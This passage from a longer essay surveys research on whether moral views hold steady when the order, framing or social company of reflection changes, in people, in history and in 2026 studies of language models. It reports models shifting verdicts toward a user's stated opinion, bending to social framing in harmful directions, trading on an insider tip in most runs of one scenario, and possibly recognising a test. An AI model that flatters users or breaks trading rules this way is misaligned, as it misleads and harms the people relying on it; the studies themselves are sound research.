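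Moderators can weaken the influence of whoever speaks first. In Deliberative Polls, they make sure groups consider all the arguments in the briefing, and the organizers strongly discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion. Participants say why a policy might work or fail, without announcing which policy they support. They also don't have to reach a joint decision, because having to do so would encourage people to give way to the majority. In the parallel worlds, by contrast, people saw which party was ahead but none of the reasons.

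The people around someone can therefore determine what that person concludes, and the procedure affects how often this happens. The evidence is strongest for opinions that people form quickly on unfamiliar questions. Even a Deliberative Poll lasts only a few days, and it measures opinions about policies rather than the values behind them.

The features that make groups agree also make their agreement harder to interpret. If ten groups of neighbours with no briefing all reached the same conclusion, that would be surprising and would rule out many accidents as explanations. Ten carefully moderated groups given the same briefing are more likely to agree, whether the briefing is fair or slanted.

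### History as a set of uncontrolled runs

Societies have had centuries to change their values, and many of them started far apart. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) outlines how historians could use such societies to test for moral progress. He imagines describing a society's values with 26 numbers between −1 and +1, such as one for racial equality and one for sexual purity. On the random walk theory, these numbers wander without direction, and people believe in progress because they approve of the values they have ended up with. On the arc of history theory, there is a best value for each number, and societies tend to move towards it, with setbacks. If the best value is 0.8, a society might go from −0.6 to −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then 0.2.

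Schwitzgebel proposes that historians decide between the theories by surveying many cultures over hundreds or thousands of years. They would look for values that societies rarely abandon once adopted, and for trends that run in the same direction in different places. He admits that this would be difficult to do well, and he gives no results.

Such a survey could be evidence against a pure random walk, but it would need a careful baseline, because a society at −0.9 has much more room to move up than down. Even random steps would tend to move it away from the extreme. A steady trend could also have a cause other than moral insight.

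Counting each society as a separate run is misleading when the societies have been in contact. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied their customs from one another. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If changes in the values of any two societies have a correlation of 0.3, the average change across 50 societies is about as uncertain as the average across three independent ones.

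The abolition of slavery illustrates the difficulty. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that abolition was far from inevitable. Slavery had existed in societies around the world for thousands of years, and before the eighteenth century hardly anyone campaigned to end it everywhere. MacAskill drew on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) attributes the British campaign partly to the efforts of Quakers and evangelicals and partly to the American Revolution, which made slavery embarrassing to both sides in a dispute about liberty. If abolition depended on a few activists and a war, a rerun of history might reach modern technology with slavery still in place.

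Others think economic change would have ended slavery anyway. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. A critic of MacAskill could accept Drescher's evidence and still argue that industrial economies would eventually have favoured wage labour, or that opponents of slavery would have found another opportunity to end it.

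Vermont, Pennsylvania, Denmark and revolutionary France all acted against slavery or the slave trade between 1777 and 1794, but these were not four separate runs. Quakers in Pennsylvania and England exchanged letters and pamphlets. France abolished slavery in its colonies after enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had risen against their owners, and Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. Britain later used treaties and its navy to stop other countries from trading in slaves. Brazil ended its trade in 1850 under pressure from British warships, so its decision can't count as another independent run.

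Shared economic pressures can make societies change in the same way even without contact. If factories make wage labour more profitable wherever people build them, isolated societies might all give up slavery. Moral reasons could still have had an effect, since people who no longer profit from slavery may find it easier to admit what was always wrong with it. But we can't infer how much of the change came from those reasons by counting the societies that made it.

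Abolition is a problem for the perturbation test on either account. If it was an accident, it might not recur in most reruns, and it would then fail the test even though nearly everyone now considers it an improvement. If economic pressures made it inevitable, it would recur and pass the test whether or not anyone had good moral reasons for it.

Before 1492, the Americas and Eurasia were much closer to independent runs, because their peoples had had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years. People on both sides of the Atlantic practised slavery, so an observer in 1491 who kept whatever values recurred would have kept slavery.

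## Experiments on language models: does more deliberation bring more stability?

Nobody can rerun Nora's year exactly, but an experimenter can come close to an exact rerun with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Each new conversation starts from the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so the experimenter can change one message, keep everything else the same, and repeat this thousands of times.

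In 2026, several research groups tested how stable language models' answers to moral questions are. They found that the models' verdicts often depend on how someone presents a case, and that letting a model think for longer makes little difference. One experiment also showed that training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgments.

### Order, pace and the user's opinion

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for moral advice. It used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. In one, someone with a small budget wonders whether to stock a charity event with cheap goods from sweatshops. Each dilemma included one consideration for an action and one against it. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5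 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, all of which could reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated every answer, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of answers, its ratings exactly matched human raters' 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time.

Swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the model's recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. On average, order made no detectable difference when the user gave both considerations in one message. When the user gave them in separate messages, so that the model replied to the first before seeing the second, the second had more influence. Presenting the considerations separately instead of together reversed 10% to 24% of recommendations.

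This is the reverse of Nora's year, in which the first book had the lasting influence. The models behaved more like the contracting process, in which earlier arguments fade. These conversations lasted at most five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), so they can't show whether the effect of order would also have faded.

When the user began by saying what they thought they should do, three of the four models moved towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. These averages are small, but individual judgments moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude showed no reliable shift. The models also gave more justifications for the user's preferred choice. Similarly, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can shift models' moral answers, including in harmful directions. An adviser like this is a poor aid to reflection, because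 it tends to confirm whatever view the person brings.

A model that always gave the same answer, whatever anyone told it, would pass all of these tests. To rule this out, Tennant and colleagues added to some conversations a new fact that should affect the answer, written by another model to count against the advice so far. For example, a model advised one user to expose a holiday resort that was exploiting local people. The user then reported that guards searched every guest's devices and luggage, and that she was leaving in two hours. In the everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the models' judgments by up to 0.66 points, about the distance from "it depends" to "do most of it", while a remark about the weather had no effect. Because the models could distinguish a relevant fact from small talk, their sensitivity to order is harder to excuse.

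Claude was the least influenced by the user's opinion, but it also responded least to new facts. New facts moved its judgments by at most 0.40 points in the everyday dilemmas, and by only 0.15 in the AI-agent dilemmas when the fact supported acting. That could be stubbornness, but the test doesn't fully separate facts from pressure. For example, the user at the resort also asked whether dropping the matter was now "the only rational choice". Claude told her to leave safely and report the resort from home, which took account of the danger without accepting her conclusion. Deciding how far a good adviser should have moved requires a moral judgment.

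Tennant and colleagues didn't measure how often the models' answers change by chance. They set the models' randomness to its minimum and ran each conversation once, because more runs would have cost too much. Models can still answer identical requests differently at that setting, so chance may explain some of the reversals. But chance alone wouldn't make all four models favour the later consideration, so order had a real effect, though its exact size is uncertain.

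### Why small changes are not all alike

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva did measure a noise floor. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. All four models are older than those in the previous study.

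Another model then edited the posts. Surface edits, which removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Point-of-view edits kept the events but retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. These changed 24.3% of verdicts.

To find the noise floor, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model every original post three times. The three verdicts disagreed for 8.3% of posts on average, ranging from 4% with the steadiest model to 13% with the least steady, so they concluded that most of the effect of surface edits was noise. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits, because three verdicts have more chances to disagree than two. One more run of an unedited post would probably have differed from the model's usual verdict only about 3% to 6% of the time. Surface edits therefore probably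 changed a few verdicts, but the change in point of view had a much larger effect by either measure.

Two things could explain why the point of view mattered so much. A third-person account hides the narrator's stake in the verdict, which a careful reader might consider when judging the story. The edits also removed the forum's style. Most verdicts on the forum favour the narrator, so the models may have learned to associate that style with innocence. In the first case, the models were responding to evidence about how far to trust the account, while in the second their verdicts were drifting. Counting the changed words can't distinguish these explanations.

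Even a one-sentence edit can be hard to classify. In one post, the narrator had questioned their girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety, and ended by asking whether they were wrong. When an edit replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The events were the same, but the new sentence does suggest something about the narrator's attitude.

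Verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed about 23% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into a separate set-up message had a similar effect. About 55% changed when the models could give free-form advice, partly because they often blamed no one in particular and another model had to infer a verdict. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 24.3%, because they come from 100 posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose so that each verdict was equally common, including the verdicts that change most easily.

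Changing a company's name can sometimes change a model's behavior. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes tests with a published scenario in which an AI stock trader can act on an insider tip. Llama 3.3 70B never broke the rules with certain company names, but broke them in 88.7% of runs under other variants. Some other models never broke the rules at all. They may have had a firm disposition against insider trading, or training may have taught them to recognize this test. If they recognized it, their stability would mostly reflect memory of the test.

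Averaging the runs can hide instability, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse, without letting the models reason first. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling did not affect the results. They gave each model six sets of violations, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders.

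In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of seven moral principles or the contradictions that prevented a ranking. This standard is strict, since a ranking counted as changed even if only two neighbouring principles swapped places. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have clear and very similar rankings. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging an ensemble could likewise produce a set of values that no run had reached.

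### Whether longer thinking helps

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the two settings in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each setting. Gemini still reasoned a little in its "instant" setting.

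Reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. When a model answered the same scenario three times under identical conditions, its answers disagreed in up to 7% of scenarios, so most of these effects were close to the variation expected from repetition alone. The models also named the ethical theory they were using. Reasoning changed this label in 9% to 19% of scenarios, but the label also varied between identical runs in 4% to 22% of scenarios.

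Reasoning didn't make the models more stable when Madur reworded a scenario. Without it, every model already gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs, and two models dropped from ten matching pairs to nine when they reasoned. Reasoning seemed to help when Madur varied details such as a person's nationality, race or age. Without it, DeepSeek was inconsistent in three of ten scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Qwen in two each, and the other models in one each. With reasoning, every model was inconsistent in only one. However, this improvement comes from just four cases across three models.

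In the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs also rose, from 5.4 out of ten to 6.7 with reasoning. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed, so some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared on a second measurement even without reasoning. Agreement across all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason, which is only a sentence or two, while Qwen used 2,639. Claude's result therefore provides little evidence about long deliberation.

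Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four older models that reason at length. Changing how they asked for a verdict still altered 19.4% of these models' verdicts, compared with 22% to 28% for the other models. The reasoning models often stopped to check their conclusions, and their verdicts were less stable when they did. When they checked under all three ways of asking, the three verdicts agreed for only 38% of posts, compared with 76% when they never checked. The checking probably didn't cause the disagreement. Different models tended to check their conclusions on the same posts, which suggests that hard cases led to both.

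Reasoning can make a model steadier on one dilemma and less steady on another. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four OpenAI models the trolley problems Switch and Push in four wordings, 100 times each. In Switch, the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini favoured diverting the trolley in 86% to 100% of answers, whatever the wording. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, ranged from 14% to 100%, largely because some wordings led it to refuse or avoid the question. In Push, by contrast, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the person, while o3 ranged from 5% to 43% and o3-mini from 2% to 71%, again partly because of refusals.

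Another model, GPT-4o-mini, answered "yes" to Switch at least 88% of the time under every wording, but this apparent stability evidently came more from a bias toward the word "yes" than from any view about trolleys. The model also answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

Himmelreich also found that a noise floor can change over time. GPT-4o answered "yes" to one wording of Switch 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% nine days later. The model version and prompt were the same, and the model's answers were stable within each session. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters. An experimenter who repeated the question on only one day would have missed the shift, and one who reworded it between the two dates might have attributed the shift to the new wording.

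Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied stability within a single piece of reasoning. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about 1,200 scenarios in four steps, and another model estimated how much each step relied on each of five ethical theories. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions from one step to the next, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of the reasoning traces. But the leading theory typically had only about a quarter of the total weight, so a small shift could count as a change.

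Huang and colleagues then tried to persuade the two open models, Llama and Qwen, to change their answers. They changed them in 88.3% of attempts when their reasoning had switched theories, and in 68.3% when it had not. This suggests that answers are harder to change when the reasoning behind them is steady, but the comparison used only 40 traces. It would be useful to compare these rates with how often the models change their answers when simply asked to reconsider.

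In a separate test, six OpenAI models matched the expected answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could use any moral theory, but 53.4% of the time when they had to use the same one throughout. Considering several theories may be part of good moral reasoning, so consistency within a run is not always desirable.

### Training a model to be consistent

The earlier experiments tested models without training them further. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a model by rewarding it for good moral arguments, hoping this would also improve its moral judgments.

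The researchers collected 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that each was a real conflict between two duties. A small model, the 4B version of Gemma 4, argued each dilemma from the viewpoint of five ethical theories and wrote eight answers for each. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders and chose the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made answers like the winning ones more likely, with a correction to discourage long answers. They never rewarded the model for reaching a particular verdict.

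The model judged arguments reasonably well. When it picked the same argument in both presentation orders, its choice matched human ratings about 79% of the time. After training, its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the trained model on new material. They gave it 680 ambiguous dilemmas with the options in both orders, 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, and 709 fables. For each fable, it had to choose the correct moral from five options. They also gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples of good answers in its prompt.

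| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

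Training cut the effect of order by more than half, but the model still sided with the narrator about as often as before. This is also instability under perturbation, because the verdict changes depending on which party tells the story. Someone who varied only the order would have concluded that the model's judgment had become much more robust.

The model also accepted the user's framing more readily. It scored its own answers for this, but a larger model's scores for the same answers also showed an increase. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to reach a firm verdict, which is easiest to do by accepting the premises in the question.

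The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse, because it was only three percentage points and finding the accepted moral of a fable tests reading as much as ethics. But nothing in the results suggests that the model's moral judgment improved.

The greater stability didn't carry over to every task either. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Prompting with examples also made the model more stable without necessarily improving its judgment. Even four randomly chosen examples reduced order reversals to 4.3%, but the model then sided with the narrator slightly more often.

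Less noise may also explain part of the drop in order reversals. The models' answers were partly random, so an undecided model would sometimes change its verdict by chance when the options were swapped. A more decisive model would do this less often, even if order influenced it as much as before. Repeating each dilemma in the same order would separate the two effects.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the model twice more with changes to the procedure. One version used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and the other also trained the model's private reasoning. Both were about as stable under reordering as the first trained model and had much of the same prescriptive style, but they sided with the narrator more often. The three runs are like a small ensemble, and many of the same changes recurred in all of them. Since the style appeared even without the novels, the researchers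 attribute it to the reward, which all three runs shared. Much of what recurred therefore looks like directional drift.

The experiment also weakens the earlier Bayesian example's assumption that random drift rarely produces agreement. In that example, drift had only a 0.05 chance of producing a nearly unanimous ensemble, which was the main reason near-unanimity raised the probability of improvement from 0.40 to 0.64. But a model might pick up an arbitrary view early in training, and later training might make it repeat whatever view it has. An accidental view might then have a 0.6 chance of producing near-unanimity. With the other figures unchanged, near-unanimity would raise the probability of improvement only to 0.44.

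Rerunning the finished model wouldn't reveal the accident in training, because every run would begin after it happened. The experimenter would have to repeat the training with different chance events, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) argues that models must be able to reproduce their reasoning consistently before anyone can meaningfully give them values. That may be true, but a model that meets this condition could still have bad values.

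### Single verdicts and lasting values

Nearly all of these experiments measured a model's verdict on one case in one conversation, which may reveal little about its values. A model that changes its advice about the sweatshop goods may still give workers' welfare as much weight as it did before.

The experiments also left out the main cause of Nora's path dependence, the influence of her early conclusions on her later reading. Each conversation began with the same weights, so a model's conclusions in one had no effect on the next. Within a conversation, an early conclusion had little time to shape later ones.

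The training experiment comes closer, because it changed the model's weights and so affected every later conversation. But the model didn't choose what to reconsider or which principles to give up. It learned to produce arguments that it would prefer as a judge, and the clearest lasting change was in how it argued.

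## How an ensemble of reflection runs would be built and read

None of the experiments on people, groups or language models combined all the parts of the perturbation test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied order and wording but allowed only a minute or two of thought, and Macy and colleagues varied who people were grouped with but gave them no arguments to consider. To test a lasting change in values, an experimenter would need longer runs, in which early conclusions can influence later reading, and would need to vary several things in the same ensemble.

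### Before the first run

The experimenter first fixes the starting point. For a person, this could be her answers to a questionnaire about her values, given twice to show how much they vary before any reflection. For a language model, it is the exact model version, its instructions and anything it remembers from earlier conversations. A company can change its model without announcing it, as Himmelreich suspected when GPT-4o's answers shifted within nine days. Doing the runs in random order keeps such a shift from looking like the effect of a perturbation.

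Next come the perturbations, each with a written reason why it should make no difference. Tennant and colleagues compare a verdict that depends on order to the claim that 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5, which anyone can recognize as a mistake without reading the working. Moral cases are seldom so clear, so the reasons need to be specific enough for a critic to dispute. For Nora, they might look like this:

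| What varies | First version | Second version | Why it should not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Singer, then Seneca | Seneca, then Singer | She can understand either book without the other |
| Framing | Her adviser speaks of lives that donations save | Her adviser speaks of lives lost without them | The numbers are the same, and she knows that a coin toss chose the wording |
| Information | A flood in Bangladesh | A drought in Kenya | Both are equally deadly and cost the same to relieve, and she has no ties to either country |
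| Company | Volunteers | Libertarians | Both groups give her the same arguments from a script |

Company is the easiest of these to dispute. The script stops either group from adding arguments, but Nora will still want the approval of whichever people she likes, and the experimenter hopes to measure that influence.

Each combination of versions needs several runs with nothing changed between them, to measure how much the answer varies by chance. The experimenter also needs a control that ought to change the answer, like the new facts that Tennant and colleagues added to some of their conversations. In Nora's control runs, she might learn that she is about to lose her job and must support her parents. The experimenter predicts that this will reduce the amount she thinks she should give by at least a specified amount.

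She also has to decide in advance how long the runs will last, because otherwise she could stop when they happened to agree. The earlier equations suggest adding a quiet period after the last book so that its temporary advantage can fade. They also suggest measuring Nora's values at least twice to see whether differences between runs are shrinking or growing.

The questions and scoring should also be fixed. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a useful precaution. After each exchange between two models, the researchers asked each model for its opinion of a statement and of its negation. A model that agrees with whatever it reads will agree with both, and reversing one score before averaging cancels out that tendency. Anyone who scores Nora's answers by hand should not know which condition they came from.

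### Sixteen versions of Nora's year

Four perturbations with two versions each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, and running each condition ten times gives 160 runs. Suppose the experimenter tracks changes in two of Nora's values, each scored from 0 to 100. Change A is in how much distant suffering matters to her compared with nearby suffering, and Change B is in how much of her spare income she thinks she should give away. All the results are invented.

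| Result | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 160 runs | +20 | +20 |
| Average with volunteers | +20.5 | +35 |
| Average with libertarians | +19.5 | +5 |
| Lowest and highest condition averages | +17 and +23 | +2 and +38 |
| Standard deviation within a condition | 6 | 6 |

The average of +20 describes change A well and change B poorly, although the first row alone makes them look equally reliable. About 60% of the runs fall within five points of the average for change A, but only about 5% do for change B. In most runs, change B is either large or small, with Nora deciding that she should give much more or only slightly more depending on who she is with.

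The average for change B also depends on how the experimenter scheduled the runs. With 120 runs with volunteers and 40 with libertarians, the average would have been +27.5 instead of +20, even though company affected Nora just as much.

The experimenter reads the other rows by comparing the variation between conditions with the variation within them. Single runs within a condition have a standard deviation of 6, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of 6/√10, or 1.9. Sixteen such averages would typically span nearly seven points even if none of the perturbations had any effect. Change A's averages span six, so they give no sign that any perturbation in the table mattered.

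For change B, company shifts the average by 30 points between two groups of 80 runs each. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than two points. Company contributes a variance of 15², or 225, and chance contributes 6², or 36, so company accounts for about 86% of the variation between runs.

Crossing the perturbations lets the experimenter use all 160 runs to measure each one, with 80 runs on either side. It can also reveal effects that appear only in combination. Suppose a value rises by 30 when Nora reads Singer first among volunteers or Seneca first among libertarians, and by 10 in the other two combinations. The average rise is 20 for each reading order and each kind of company, so neither perturbation seems to matter until the experimenter compares the four combinations.

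Large variation within conditions would point to a different problem, which is that chance largely determines where Nora ends up. For example, runs under identical conditions might move a value anywhere from −20 to +60. The experimenter could detect this from the unperturbed repeats alone.

### How large a difference matters

A statistically significant effect from a perturbation should not be enough to say that a change fails, because significance depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the effect. By the usual standard, a difference of about 1.9 points is significant with 80 runs on each side, and 0.2 points would be enough with 8,000. Hardly any influence has an effect of exactly zero, so almost every change would fail if the ensemble were large enough. With only two runs on each side, even a difference of ten points would not be significant.

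The experimenter should instead decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If five points on the scale is about the least that would alter what Nora does with her money, the threshold could be five. The measured difference is only an estimate, so the experimenter compares its whole range of uncertainty with the threshold. For change A, company makes a difference of one point, give or take 1.9, so the true difference probably lies between −0.9 and 2.9. Change A passes because that whole range is below five. Change B fails because its range runs from about 28 to 32. If the measured difference were four points, the range would include five, and the experimenter would need more runs.

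Drug regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original. The manufacturer has to show that any difference is small, and failing to find a difference is not enough. Nora's threshold is a judgment about what matters in her life, and someone with a larger income might reasonably choose a different one.

### Replacing people with simulations

Nora can't repeat the year, so a study with human runs would need 160 people with similar starting values, randomly assigned to the conditions. It would show how the perturbations affect people like Nora on average, but not what Nora herself would have concluded in the other conditions. It would also be expensive, and even well-funded deliberation exercises are rarely repeated. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a benchmark that compares AI systems' influence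 on opinions with that of Deliberative Polls. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that they have to assume another random sample of the public would have changed its mind in much the same way.

Reflection would be easier to rerun with simulated people. In March 2023 Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, published *A proposal for importing society's values* and presented it as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted AI systems to settle contested questions, such as which jokes a chatbot should refuse to tell, the way an informed cross-section of the public would.

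Leike proposed first collecting such questions and paying people from varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI assistants to look up facts. Each person would also write a page or two about the experiences behind their views. Developers would then train a language model to imitate every participant, given that person's background. Copies of the model with different backgrounds would discuss each new question, and a vote or negotiated compromise would produce an answer. Leike estimated that a real panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while simulating tens of hours of human discussion would cost a dollar.

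Leike's proposal includes a version of the perturbation test. He wanted developers to rerun each discussion with a different mix of participants and measure how much the outcome changed, and suggested doing the same with different voting rules. He also raised the problem of path dependence, asking how a simulated person who knows nothing about a topic could get help with it without being pushed onto a path that decides the outcome.

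Leike didn't want the simulated people to make moral progress on their own. He aimed to represent the values people hold today, so developers would wait for real people to change their minds and then record new discussions. He wanted continual checks against real panels, and he thought it was technically hard to simulate someone changing their mind over a long discussion. An ensemble of simulated reflection would have to do this.

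### How closely simulations match people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to other questions. The 85% figure that made the study's first version famous is the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

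A later revision of the paper used Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. Given an interview and a survey, it predicted 72.8% of people's answers to a large social survey, while people repeated 79.5% of their own. The old measure divides the first figure by the second, which gives 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer to each question, with no information about the individual, would score 59.3%, or 75% by that measure. The simulations therefore covered about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own answers.

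The simulations did less well when people had to choose what to do with real money. In five economic games, simulations based on interviews and surveys were no more accurate than those based on age, sex, political leaning and similar facts. This is a reason to be cautious about an experiment on how much Nora will give away.

Results were poorer still when the questions were further from the information the model had about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated people from their answers to more than 500 questions and compared the simulations with the same people in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the simulation's was only 0.20. The simulations were 74.8% accurate, compared with 62.9% for random answers and 73.4%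 for a model given no information about the person. Simulations based on just 14 demographic facts did about as well as those based on all the answers, at 74.6%.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of personality predictions, reports that most models' answers stayed near the population average or the model's own default. Such answers can have a low average error without capturing any particular person. Reflection takes people to questions they have not considered before, so weaker results like these are probably a better guide to simulated runs than stronger ones.

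Park and colleagues measured two distortions that would directly affect an ensemble. Their simulated people varied less than real ones, with a standard deviation 87% as large, so a noise floor taken from simulations might be too low. The simulated people also overreacted to experiments, with a typical effect 4.9 times as large as in the real participants across five published experiments. In one experiment, the real effect was close to zero, but simulations based on surveys showed a clear effect in one direction and simulations based on demographics showed a clear effect in the other. A simulated Nora might therefore seem to depend on her company much more than the real one does. The simulations did rank the five effects roughly correctly by size, so they could still help an experimenter choose which perturbations to try on people.

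### Simulated people in discussion

A simulated person also has to change her mind for the right kind of cause. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this with six language models. The simulated citizens exchanged arguments and often changed their positions, but they made similar changes when they couldn't see one another's contributions. Restating their starting positions greatly reduced the changes. Another test used the records of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The citizens simulated from these records matched neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way its opinions changed.

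This suggests another control for the company perturbation: the experimenter could repeat some runs with the companions' messages hidden from Nora. If she changes just as much, the discussion did not cause the change, even if the transcript reads as if the participants persuaded one another.

How easily simulated people change their opinions seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the discussion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) placed five copies of a model, with different starting opinions, in a 20-round discussion. The copies gave the group's opinions a weight of over 80% on average. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), opinions tended to shift abruptly where a standard mathematical model spread the change over many steps. A simulation that jumps from one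 position to another could miss Nora's path dependence, which comes from a principle that slowly gains strength.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) is the closest existing study to an ensemble of long runs. It used about 1,200 simulated people based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each person had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values. Each took part in about six conversations, on subjects such as unemployment benefits and water limits for farmers. After every conversation, a summary of it and of any change in the person's views was added to their memory, so earlier conversations could affect later ones.

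Atif and colleagues assigned values to simulated people, and another model judged the values those people expressed. In their first two conversations, only 44% of the people simulated by GPT-4o clearly expressed their assigned values, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Few seemed to change after that. By the same standard, 2% drifted with GPT-4o, 4% with Gemini and 6% with Gemma. These drift figures are probably somewhat low, because they compare the first two conversations with a person's whole history, which includes those two.

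An experimenter who measured change only from the first conversation would have found very stable values, but in most cases not the values she meant to study. She should therefore check a simulated person's values after the set-up and before the reflection begins.

The errors also leaned toward values that were both traditional and survival-oriented. Atif and colleagues had assigned such values to about 10% of the simulated people, but by the end the judge placed 18% in that group for GPT-4o, 37% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. The group with moderate values on both scales shrank in all three models. Because all three erred in the same direction, checking one model against another would have seemed to provide independent confirmation. Some of the distortion came from the demographic details. In a smaller test without them, with 82 simulated people, GPT-4o clearly expressed the assigned values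 71% of the time, and most of those people ended roughly where they had started.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on a model's reading of each conversation. Two of the three models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may follow their instructions better.

### Where long conversations lead

When models talk for long enough, the conversation may move towards an attractor that has little to do with its starting point. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025) describes free conversations between two copies of Claude. In 90% to 100% of them, the models soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Many conversations then moved on to profuse gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in emoji or near silence. Anthropic had not trained the models to do this and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared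 within 50 turns in about 13% of tests in which the models had a specific task or role.

Researchers can measure an attractor more exactly with a version of the children's game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues had a model rewrite a text, passed the result to another copy to rewrite, and continued along the chain. They plotted a property of the final text, such as how positive it was, against the same property of the original. The points follow a line with a slope of 1 if the chain preserves the property, and a flat line if every chain ends at the same value. The attractor is the value at which the line predicts no change between the original text and the final one.

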